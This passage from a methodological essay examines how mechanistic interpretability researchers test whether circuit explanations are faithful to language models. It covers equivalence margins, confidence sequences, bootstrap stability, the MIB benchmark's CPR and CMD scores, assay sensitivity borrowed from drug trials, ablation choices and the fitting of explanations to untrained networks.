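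Their two more flexible tests do put the burden of proof on the claimant, but they compare the circuit with random circuits instead of the full model. For *sufficiency*, a circuit has to be closer to the model than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The circuits for indirect object identification and the greater-than task passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30%. These results are solid, but they resemble showing that a drug beats a placebo, and they don't limit how far the circuit falls short of the model.

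For *partial necessity*, removing the circuit has to do more damage than removing a random set of connections of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random connections came from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. Strangely, removing either of the two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than removing everything when activations were replaced with ones from prompts with key words swapped, but not when they were set to zero. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by.

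### Certificates that survive repeated checking

The usual confidence interval assumes that the researcher chose the sample size in advance and looked at the result once. Interpretability researchers usually run a few hundred prompts, look at the result, and then decide whether to continue. If someone checks a test at the 5% level ten times as the data come in and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 19%.

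Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this with a *confidence sequence*, which gives an interval after every measurement. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can check as often as they like and stop whenever the result is good enough.

The method requires the researcher to declare which inputs and which interventions on the network the claim covers, and how each test is scored from 0 to 1. It then estimates the average score over those inputs and interventions. The researcher also sets a threshold, such as 0.90, and the method certifies the explanation once the lower end of the interval for the average reaches it. If the score is the rate of agreement with the full model, a threshold of 0.90 is the same as a margin of 0.10 on disagreement.

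Asiaee compares two ways to construct the intervals. The simpler one depends only on the number of measurements, and it is very cautious. The better one uses betting. Imagine a gambler who doubts that the true average is $m$. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each new score $y_t$ will be above or below $m$. After $n$ scores the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,(y_t - m)\bigr)$$

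where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before seeing $y_t$. If the true average really is $m$, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So a researcher can discard any value of $m$ against which the gambler has reached 20. The values that remain form the 95% interval. It shrinks quickly when the scores vary little, as they do for an explanation that almost always agrees with the model.

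The first experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee used several methods to simplify one of its layers from 512 units to 256 or fewer, and tested the results with swaps. Each test takes two images and replaces some of the units' values for the first image with their values for the second, in both the full network and the simplified one. It then scores whether the two networks output the same digit. Each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped in the mild version and a 50% chance in the severe version.

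| How 512 units became 256 | Agreement, mild swaps | Tests needed to certify 0.90 | Agreement, severe swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned replacement for the removed units | 0.984 | 93 | 0.559 |
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.990 | 64 | 0.689 |
| Removing units at random | 0.954 | 249 | 0.521 |

The targets were 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The learned replacement reached 0.95 after 342 tests with betting, compared with 9,849 with the simpler intervals. Its estimate is 0.984, so it has no realistic chance of reaching 0.99, even with more tests. Under severe swaps, none of the simplified networks could be certified even at 0.90.

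So the same explanation is comfortably certified under one declared test and falls far short under another. Asiaee regards this as an advantage of having to declare the interventions, and recommends reporting results at several intervention strengths. Without the swap rate, "certified at 0.90" is close to meaningless. The bottom row of the table shows that throwing away half of the units at random was enough for a 0.90 certificate under mild swaps, so although the statistics are sound, 0.90 is a low bar on this test.

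The choice of score also affects the measured fidelity. In a separate comparison with severe swaps, fidelity was 0.674 using agreement on the digit and 0.578 using a score based on KL divergence, and the intervals did not overlap. Under milder swaps, the scores were statistically indistinguishable.

The second experiment used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, copied in the activations of selected attention heads from the correct prompt, and measured how much of the logit difference came back. This is a retained share with the corrupted run as the baseline, except that Asiaee limits it to between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads all recovered between 0.959 and 0.972. A three-head circuit needed 110 samples for a 0.90 certificate and 840 for a 0.95 certificate. The 13-head circuit needed 102 and 357 samples for the same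 certificates.

Three heads can earn a certificate even though Wang and colleagues needed 26 to get 87%, because the two tests measure different things. Asiaee's three heads copy the right name to the output, and their activations from the correct prompt already contain the work of the earlier heads that found the name. The certificate is good evidence that these heads deliver the answer, but it doesn't show that three heads can work it out on their own.

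Asiaee's framework also accounts for how researchers choose circuits and interventions. Testing many circuits and reporting only the best can make results look better than they are, so the researcher has to divide the permitted error among all the candidates. A 5% error rate over 100 circuits leaves 0.05% for each. A researcher who focuses on interventions that seem likely to cause failures can reweight the results so that the average still applies to the declared interventions. In the digit network, this targeted sampling made certification slower, and random sampling exposed a poor explanation about as quickly.

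The framework doesn't supply the threshold. Asiaee states that a certificate applies to a given score and a given set of interventions, and can't establish that they capture the mechanism. It can show that agreement is at least 0.90, but the user has to justify why 0.90 is enough.

### A margin with a reason behind it

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used TOST with a margin of 0.03 and gave a reason for that margin. Carmichael studied *probes*, small predictors trained on a model's internal activations, here to estimate when the model is making an error. Carmichael wanted to know whether a linear probe misses something that a more flexible two-layer probe would find. Each probe's score was its rank correlation with the model's actual error, after removing what the model's confidence already predicts.

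The test compared the two kinds of probe, trained with matching settings, on ten language models. Carmichael calculated the average difference in score across the models. Its 90% interval fell inside ±0.03, so the probes counted as equivalent.

Carmichael based the margin on how much a probe's score varies with which of the model's best three layers it reads from, a choice Carmichael already treated as unimportant. Across the models tested, the scores from these layers differed by less than 0.015, and Carmichael doubled that limit to get 0.03. The reasoning resembles the European Medicines Agency's 2005 suggestion of looking at the differences between drugs that doctors use interchangeably. If nobody minds which of three good layers a probe reads from, a similar difference between two types of probe shouldn't matter much either.

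That is a better justification than any of the fixed percentages for circuits has, but it is incomplete. Carmichael doesn't explain the doubling, and without it the margin would be half as wide. The conclusion also depends on training both probes with the same settings. When Carmichael tuned the two-layer probe separately for each model, it outscored the linear probe by 0.024 to 0.067 on the seven models with a clear signal, and by more than 0.03 on six of them. So the linear probe was equivalent to a two-layer probe trained the same way, but probably not to the best two-layer probe available.

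Carmichael compared two probes, which is an easier problem than comparing a circuit with the model it explains. A user could pick either probe, but nobody picks a circuit over the full model to do the task, so the variation that people already ignore is harder to identify for a circuit.

### Circuits that change with the sample

TOST and confidence sequences can both be used to infer how a circuit would perform on new prompts, but they treat the circuit as fixed. A drug is fixed before its trial starts, whereas researchers usually find a circuit by running a search on a sample of prompts, and a different sample can lead to a different circuit.

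In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits differ when the search is repeated on resampled prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters on three tasks: indirect object identification, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. They resampled by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 100 new sets of the same size at random from each set of prompts, allowing repeats. They ran the entire search again on each new set and compared the circuits by the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either.

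The average index was 0.561. Two circuits with that index and 100 connections each would share about 72 connections. Circuits were more stable across sets of newly generated prompts, with an index of 0.790, and across paraphrased prompts, with an index of 0.799. Bootstrapping may exaggerate the instability somewhat, since each resampled set repeats some prompts and leaves out over a third of the originals.

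Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found that a connection's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The fast approximations that most searches use increased this variation, often to more than the average effect.

These figures need some care, because many of the circuits were poor. The bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts on average, so a test against almost any margin would have rejected many of them. Differences between circuits that perform equally well would be more worrying, and there is some evidence of these. On the greater-than task in one of the Llama models, six of seven search settings produced circuits whose answers differed from the model's on 19% or 20% of prompts.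 One of these six circuits had 28 connections and another had only 10, and the Jaccard index between them was 0.086. A performance test can't separate these two, since they would pass or fail together.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and they tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This threshold also needs a justification, but it addresses stability, which a margin on performance leaves out.

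Researchers should find a circuit on one set of prompts and run the margin test on another. Otherwise the circuit has an advantage on the prompts used to select it, and the confidence interval will be too favourable. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, note that circuit researchers don't always use a separate set. Passing on new prompts supports only the particular circuit tested. To claim that it is *the* mechanism for a task, researchers also need evidence that another sample of prompts would have led them to much the same circuit.

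### Whether outscoring the model should count as a failure

TOST limits the gap in both directions, while many thresholds for circuits only set a minimum. Hanna and Mueller's results show how much this choice can matter. They studied how Pythia-70m, a small language model, handles sentence openings that can be read in two ways. In "After the politician signed the bill", for example, the bill is what the politician signed if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. For this type of sentence, they found a circuit of 65 sparse features with a retained share of 3.48, or 348%, measured on the logit difference between the two continuations. For another type, such as "The guitarist knew the song", a circuit of 155 features had a share of 0.20.

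Under a rule requiring at least 80%, the first circuit would pass and the second would fail. Hanna and Mueller treat both figures as signs that important features are missing. They think the first circuit probably lacks many of the features that push the score in the opposite direction. When they lowered the threshold for including a feature, the share moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, and came close only with many hundreds of features. Under a rule with only a minimum, adding those features would not count in the circuit's favour, even though it makes the circuit a better description of the model.

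An exaggerated score can also mislead anyone who uses the circuit to predict the model. If the model's logit difference were 1 and the baseline 0, the model would make one continuation less than 3 times as likely as the other. A circuit with a share of 3.48 would make the same continuation about 32 times as likely, so it would predict the right preference but greatly overstate its strength.

Hanna and Mueller wanted to show that some of the model's most influential features track grammar, and none of this undermines that. When they turned features for subjects, objects and clause boundaries up or down, the model's preferred reading reversed. Doing the same to random features changed nothing. They say they can't claim to have described the full mechanism.

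The claim should therefore determine whether the test has one limit or two. A claim that certain parts are enough to produce the behaviour is a non-inferiority claim, so the test needs only a lower limit. If the researcher claims that the circuit is how the model produces the behaviour, that is an equivalence claim, and the test also needs an upper limit because a circuit that scores far too high has failed. The MIB benchmark scores circuits in both ways for much the same reason. The two limits can differ, as long as the researcher has a reason for each.

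If a circuit's true gap is zero, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of passing needs about 38% more prompts for a two-sided test (TOST) than for a one-sided test with the same margin. That is hardly an obstacle when a template can generate the prompts, and it seems reasonable to expect a two-sided test from anyone who describes a circuit as the model's mechanism.

The score must also be able to reflect performance above the original model's. Asiaee's agreement score for the digit network can, because it counts a disagreement whenever the simplified network outputs a different digit, whatever the cause. But Asiaee caps the recovery score for GPT-2 at 1 on every prompt, so a circuit that recovered 348% of the logit difference each time would receive a perfect score.

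## The view that explanations should be compared across all thresholds

A fixed share, a cost limit and a margin all require a number that separates acceptable gaps from unacceptable ones. Some researchers think much of the field's work can be done without one. They compare explanations, or the methods that find them, with each other across a range of sizes, or with random circuits. This lets them judge which is better without deciding how good an explanation must be to be acceptable.

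### From a curve to two numbers

The best-known version is MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. Most methods for finding circuits give every component or connection an importance score, then keep the highest-scoring ones, which requires a cut-off. MIB is meant to compare methods, and a single cut-off could favour whichever method happened to do well there, so the benchmark scores a series of circuits from each method at different cut-offs.

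Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe how this worked in an open competition. For each model and task, a team supplied either importance scores or nine circuits, containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the network. The benchmark used resample ablation, with substitutes from prompts that call for a different answer, and calculated each circuit's retained share from the logit difference. Write $f(k)$ for the retained share of a circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the network. Two areas summarise the curve:

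$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(k)\right|dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a flat line at 1, and 0 is best.

If no circuit outscores the full model, CMD equals 1 minus CPR. This is roughly the case in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which ranks methods by these two scores. On indirect object identification, one existing method has a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03. The relation no longer holds when circuits outscore the full model. Suppose a method's circuits retain none of the model's performance until they contain half of the network, and after that score twice as high as the full model. The shortfall and the excess cancel in CPR, giving a seemingly perfect score of 1, but add up in CMD, where the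 resulting 1 is a very bad score.

CMD counts a gap in either direction, so it corresponds to an equivalence claim. CPR is closer to a non-inferiority claim, though neither score includes a margin. CPR also rewards a circuit for exceeding the full model's performance, whereas a drug that far outperforms its comparator gets no extra credit in a non-inferiority test. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding helpful parts and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm.

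Even a useless ranking gets a CPR above 0, because every curve reaches 1 once the circuit is the entire network. If the share stays at 0 until the circuit includes half of the network and then rises in a straight line to 1, the area under the curve is 0.25. Random rankings score about the same, with CPRs of 0.24 to 0.27 in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026).

### Leading results

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit part of the 2025 competition. These are the results on hidden test data for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG, a standard method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients, is included for comparison.

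| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Nikankin's team: drop connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Brunello's team: score whole paths through the network | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| Mondorf's team: average the scores of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 |

Across all the tasks, Arad and colleagues name Nikankin's team as the best on CMD and Mondorf's on CPR, so the winner depends on which score is used.

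The two columns can't describe the same circuits. Circuits with an average share of 1.85 would have an average distance from 1, or CMD, of at least 0.85, but the table gives 0.03. Presumably each method supplied one set of circuits for each score, for example by keeping the most helpful connections for CPR and the most influential ones, helpful or not, for CMD. That is reasonable when the aim is to compare methods.

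Newer methods reach much higher CPRs. *Matryoshka attribution* introduced MAttr, a method that learns its ranking by training, and reported CPRs between 4.0 and 8.3 on eight tasks. A CPR of 8.3 means the circuits' scores averaged more than eight times the full model's, measured from the baseline. Their CMD must therefore be at least 7.3, about ten times worse than a random ranking's.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) tested MAttr's released circuits on MIB against those of the paper's own method, which scores attention heads in groups so that backup heads can't hide each other's effects. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but the new method did better on CMD, averaging about 0.24 across twelve combinations of model and task, compared with 0.92 for MAttr. Random rankings averaged roughly 0.7 in the 2025 competition, so by this score MAttr's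 circuits were further from the model than random ones.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object to how both scores weight circuit size. Circuits with 1 to 2% of the network count as much as those with 50 to 51%, although almost any ranking has recovered the behaviour by the larger size and nobody can read a circuit that large. A method whose circuits recovered none of the behaviour below 1% of the network and all of it above 1% would have a CMD of about 0.01. Their proposed replacement, the circuit recognition score (CRS), averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale and counts any share above 1 as 1.

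Two curves for subject–verb agreement show how much comparing across thresholds matters. In one, circuits recover the behaviour from the smallest sizes onward, while in the other, recovery stays at zero until the circuits include about 1% of the network and then overshoots.

| | CPR | 1 − CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early curve | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Late curve | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The argument for small circuits seems right, and the new score wasn't tailored to its inventors' method, since MAttr beats that method on the score in the MIB comparison. But the cap at 1, like Asiaee's, gives a perfect score to a circuit that greatly exaggerates the model's preference.

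All three scores measure only how well the circuit performs alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a score for how much removing the circuit harms the intended task, and another that subtracts the average harm to other tasks. On the language model Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP-IG matched the best methods at disabling the intended task on four of five tasks. But on three of the five, removing the circuit it found harmed the other tasks more on average than the intended one.

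### When the ranking changes with the threshold

The best argument for looking at the whole curve comes from Elimadi's study of GPT-2 small, published in September 2026. Elimadi tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to reverse-engineer. During this training, an attack repeatedly nudges the model's representations of words in whatever direction most increases its error, and the model learns to predict well anyway. Elimadi trained one copy of the model this way and another normally, on the same billion tokens of text. Both models still chose the right name in more than 99% of prompts. Elimadi then compared how many connections a circuit needed in each model to reach a given retained share.

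| Retained share required | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A researcher who checked only the 70% threshold would conclude that adversarial training makes circuits larger. At 80% or 85% it seems to make no difference, and at 90% it makes them four times smaller. All of these thresholds are within or near the range that circuit researchers use.

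The ties are partly due to the spacing of the sizes tested. Elimadi tried 16 sizes, each about double the last, so a tie at 1,000 means only that both models reached the threshold between 512 and 1,000 connections. The difference at 90% is more reliable. The standard model's curve is almost flat there, rising from 0.87 with 1,000 connections to only 0.91 with 8,000, so a small change in the threshold greatly changes the size of the circuit. The result at 90% and above also held for the other adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's robustness checks, and for a pair of models trained on different text.

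Elimadi sets a floor of 85% for calling something a circuit, which excludes the 70% row. Without that row, adversarial training never looks worse, so the conclusion depends on the floor, which is itself a threshold.

Replacing the thresholds with an area doesn't settle the comparison, because the result depends on the scale used for circuit size. Elimadi used a logarithmic scale and got areas under the curve of 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one, the opposite of the result at 90%. On a linear scale, which MIB uses, the same measurements give about 0.94 and 0.96, which puts the adversarially trained model slightly ahead. Choosing a scale still involves a judgment about which circuit sizes matter, although that judgment is harder to see than a threshold.

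### Fixing the performance and comparing the sizes

Researchers can also require the same performance from every circuit and compare the circuits' sizes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models), so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Using mean ablation, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 on each task. At that loss, the right continuation gets a probability of about 86% on average.

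The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well. Gao and colleagues give no reason for choosing a target of 0.15, but the sparse model's circuits remained roughly 16 times smaller when they varied it. The view is most convincing in cases like this, where the comparison comes out the same at every threshold and so no particular threshold needs to be justified.

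The target is less informative about faithfulness because it sets how well a circuit must do the task, not how closely it must match its own model. A circuit with a loss of 0.15 is a near-perfect match for a model with a loss of 0.14 but a poor one for a model with a loss of 0.01. The researchers also rescaled and shifted each circuit's output scores before measuring the loss, because pruned models were often badly calibrated, though they were unsure whether this was principled. This kind of correction might have fixed the overconfident explanation of the bracket network.

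They checked that deleting the circuits severely damaged the model's performance, but they concede that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. A prediction based on one of the circuits provided better evidence. This circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

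### Comparison with random circuits

A circuit can also be ranked against random circuits. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that splits each activation into the part due to a chosen component and the rest, then follows both parts through the network. The paper used the random-circuit test of Shi and colleagues to check that the resulting circuits' performance wasn't due to chance.

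| Task | Size of the circuit | Beat at least 80% of random circuits up to |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.4% of the model | about 60% of the model |
| Greater-than | 5.5% | about 60% |
| Docstring | 31.3% | about 80% |

Hsu and colleagues summarise this as "80% more faithful", but the 80% is the proportion of random circuits beaten, not the size of the advantage. They repeated the sampling only ten times. If that means ten random circuits at each size, beating eight of them is compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%.

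They also compared circuits of equal size, adding attention heads one at a time in order of importance and, as a control, in random order. On all three tasks, their method reached a retained share of 1 with fewer heads than an earlier gradient-based method. Circuits of the same size that researchers had found by hand did even better. But reaching 1 is weaker evidence of a match than it sounds, because a curve that climbs from 0 to 1.5 has to pass through 1.

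Random circuits can expose a test so easy that almost any set of parts would pass, as with the mild swaps in Asiaee's digit network. But a random circuit containing only 0.4% of the model will almost always be useless, so beating one of that size proves very little.

### Whether the best explanation is good enough

One method always ranks first, even if none is good enough to rely on. In the 2025 competition, the best CMD for Llama 3.1 was 0.00 on arithmetic and 0.18 on the harder of two sets of school science questions. A score of 0.18 means that the top method's circuits were off by an average of 18% of the distance between the full model and the baseline.

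Defenders can answer that the benchmark exists to compare methods, and that better methods help whatever margin people eventually choose. For example, Arora and colleagues used MIB to test whether a different way of estimating importance could replace the one used in MIB's two best baselines, and they didn't need a cut-off. This is a good defence of the benchmark, but anyone who makes it concedes that a high rank doesn't make an explanation faithful.

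Supporters of this view can also point out that CMD does more than rank explanations, because a score of 0 has a fixed meaning and 0.18 is clearly far from it. But a reader who distrusts the science-question circuits for that reason has applied a threshold to CMD. Such a threshold would be harder to defend than one for a single circuit, because CMD averages over many circuits, and most of the average comes from circuits too large to use.

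Publishing the whole curve is the better reply, because readers can then apply their own margins, as they can with a published confidence interval. A reader who needs only a rough account of how Elimadi's two models pick a name can treat them as about equally easy to explain, but accounting for 95% of the behaviour takes 16,000 connections in one model and 2,000 in the other.

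## The view that no margin helps unless the test can expose a wrong explanation

A small performance gap can mean that the explanation is good or that the test can't tell good explanations from bad ones. Judging the gap by shares, costs, margins or curves doesn't show which is true. If the test can't tell them apart, a stricter margin may not help, because bad explanations may meet it too. Drug regulators say such a test lacks *assay sensitivity*.

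### Why an insensitive trial favours sameness

The FDA's *E10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, the American text of the ICH E10 guideline from 2000, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The European Medicines Agency's 2025 draft defines it as the ability to detect a difference between the new drug and the comparator if there is one.

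Suppose the comparator beats a placebo by 10 points and the new drug beats it by only 4. The new drug is 6 points worse than the comparator, so it should fail a 4-point margin. But if half of the patients in each group stop taking their pills and get no benefit, the average effects shrink to 5 and 2 points. The difference between the drugs is then only 3 points, and the new drug will pass as non-inferior in a large enough trial. In a trial against a placebo, the missed pills would instead have cut the new drug's advantage from 4 points to 2 and made it harder to show that the drug works. A less sensitive trial therefore makes it easier to claim that two drugs are similar, and unlike a trial that finds a difference, one that finds none hasn't shown that it could detect one.

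The confidence-interval rule penalises noise, but it doesn't protect against missed pills, which pull the estimated difference between the drugs towards zero. The FDA points out that companies running non-inferiority trials have a strong reason to reduce noise but a much weaker one to prevent errors that make two drugs look alike, such as enrolling patients who would have recovered anyway or who don't have the disease.

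In some diseases, even well-run trials are often insensitive. Drugs for depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies that have worked in many trials often fail to beat a placebo in others, because patients on placebo also improve or because the drug's effect is small or variable. If a new drug matches an old one in such a trial, both may have had no effect. The European Medicines Agency advises against non-inferiority trials without a placebo group in these areas.

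### What a third arm can and cannot show

A *three-arm trial* assigns patients at random to the new drug, the comparator or a placebo. Comparing the last two tests whether the trial can detect a known drug effect. In the example above, the comparator would beat the placebo by 5 points instead of the usual 10, which would warn the company that something had gone wrong. The agency considers this the best design scientifically but often hard to justify ethically. It may be acceptable if the disease is short-lived or progresses slowly, and if a limited time on placebo does no lasting harm. Without a placebo group, the company has to use past trials to argue that this one was sensitive, and that argument depends heavily on the constancy assumption.

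Interpretability researchers don't have this ethical problem, because their third arm is a fully ablated model, which requires one extra run per prompt. Anyone who calculates a retained share with an ablated baseline already has scores for all three arms. If the full model and the ablated model score about the same, the test provides no evidence about the explanation.

The third arm establishes less for an explanation than for a drug. Regulators mainly want to know whether patients get better, and a drug that works by an unexpected mechanism still works, whereas an explanation is a claim about the mechanism. Beating an ablated model shows that the test can distinguish a working network from a broken one, but a wrong explanation can still describe a working network. For example, the three heads that were certified on indirect object identification deliver the right name but don't work out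 which name is right.

The usual circuit test also does not check what the researcher says the parts do. It runs the heads without using the descriptions of their roles, so Wang and colleagues' 26 heads would score 87% even if the paper had described every role wrongly. No margin on that score can expose a false description. Testing the descriptions requires interventions whose predicted results depend on the roles, as in causal scrubbing.

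Assay sensitivity covers this problem because, by definition, a trial that has it can detect *less effective* treatments as well as useless ones. A placebo mainly checks for the useless ones. Drug companies sometimes also give one group a low dose, and the equivalent for an interpretability test is an explanation with a known defect. Some tests fail this check. For example, a digit-recognising network with half of one layer's units removed at random still received a 0.90 certificate under mild swaps.

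### Floors and ceilings

A test can also be insensitive because the score it uses has no room to change. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gave GPT-2 small two tasks. In the first, the model saw four common words followed by the first three again and had to supply the fourth, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. In the second, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20, and it was never right.

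When the model's accuracy is 0%, it can't fall further, so an empty circuit would match it perfectly. Near 100%, accuracy falls only if the damage is large enough to change the model's top answer. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which can still change in both cases. On the copying task, the right word's probability averaged about 44% (a geometric average). Removing any one of the five most influential heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which would bring the probability down to about 29%. A word with a probability of 29% can easily still be the top answer, so a margin on accuracy could miss the loss of a head even when that loss lowers the right word's probability by about a third.

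Huang also found that an existing piece of code for removing a head didn't remove it. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The code set a slice of the result to zero after this mixing, so it deleted a blend of every head in the layer. The effects it measured barely correlated with those from the corrected version (0.06), and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. Testing a fully ablated model would probably not have revealed the mistake, since zeroing every slice removes everything in both versions. Huang's corrected code includes an automatic check that it zeroes the requested head and nothing else.

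Huang selected the five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half, comparing them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 drawn from the same layers. The chosen heads had an average effect of 0.41, compared with 0.03 and 0.05 for the two control groups, and none of the 2,000 sets matched it. To test whether the heads were specific to copying or important for everything, Huang then subtracted their effect on arithmetic. The remaining advantage was 0.14 (p = 0.078), and it fell to 0.06 (p = 0.27) in a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance. The heads clearly affect copying, but they may not be specific to it. Comparing them with random heads on copying alone could not have revealed this possibility.

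### Scores that depend on the method

In 2024, Miller and colleagues tested how much a published circuit's score depends on seemingly minor choices in the test. They identified six, including what to substitute for the removed activations and whether to remove whole components or individual connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole components, and got a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues removed individual connections instead, which fits the original claim better, the median score was well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also fell when the other components were removed at every position in the sentence, instead of respecting the positions named in the circuit. Some combinations of choices gave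 scores below 0%. Wang and colleagues also averaged the logit differences before taking the ratio, but taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure.

So this circuit would pass or fail a 15% margin depending on decisions few readers would notice. Miller and colleagues don't think there is always a correct choice, because the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation. That is a reasonable defence of the variation, but it means researchers need to choose the task before they see the score.

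Newer work has standardized some of these choices, but the problem remains. The MIB benchmark prescribes one form of resample ablation, which makes its scores comparable but doesn't show that the test is sensitive. In 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared two ways of testing the same connections in five language models. The strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit. The looser test, which the paper describes as standard in most circuit work, keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. The looser test was very insensitive. For an incomplete circuit, consisting of a core of connections common to several circuits, it gave an accuracy 22 percentage points higher than the strict test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest.

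The type of ablation also mattered. Under resample ablation, the circuits from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Under mean ablation, the circuits' accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the five models, and under zero ablation the circuits from the three largest models performed near chance. The search that found the circuits used resample ablation, so testing with resample ablation favours them.

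### Perfect scores on untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that appeared to track the people's emotions. They had tested so many locations in the brain that some matched by chance, and standard analyses at the time didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a deeper version of this problem. Several interpretability methods find plausible explanations even in untrained networks with random weights.

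*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested a high-level causal model, which describes a network as if it were running a short algorithm, for indirect object identification. The algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Juana and Kristi ... Juana gave it to") or ABBA ("Juana and Kristi ... Kristi gave it to"), and it uses that order to pick the answer.

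To test such a claim, researchers run the network on two prompts, take the part of its internal state that supposedly holds the variable, and copy that part from one run into the other. If the claim is right, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the fraction of these swaps in which it does, and a score of 100% means a gap of zero.

The variable rarely sits in a few identifiable neurons, so researchers train an *alignment map* $\phi$ to find it. The map is an invertible function that rewrites the network's state $\mathbf{h}$ as a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The swap then becomes

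$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\bigl(\text{swap}(\phi(\mathbf{h}_1),\, \phi(\mathbf{h}_2))\bigr)$$

where "swap" replaces those numbers in the first list with the ones from the second. Most researchers require $\phi$ to be linear, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction does.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that each layer's state identifies the input exactly and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that produces it. Roughly, a powerful enough map can identify the input from a layer's state and select a state that makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires, so the map can compute the algorithm's steps while the network only has to pass information along.

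Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps could reach 100% on models of every size, even with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to manage the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it doesn't cover these untrained models, but the experiments show that the same problem occurs in them.

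This is the clearest case where tightening the margin is useless, because an explanation of a network that has learned nothing passes with a margin of zero. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting that need not work on new inputs. But they measured the 100% on examples held out from training, so the maps did generalise, at least to new prompts of the same kind.

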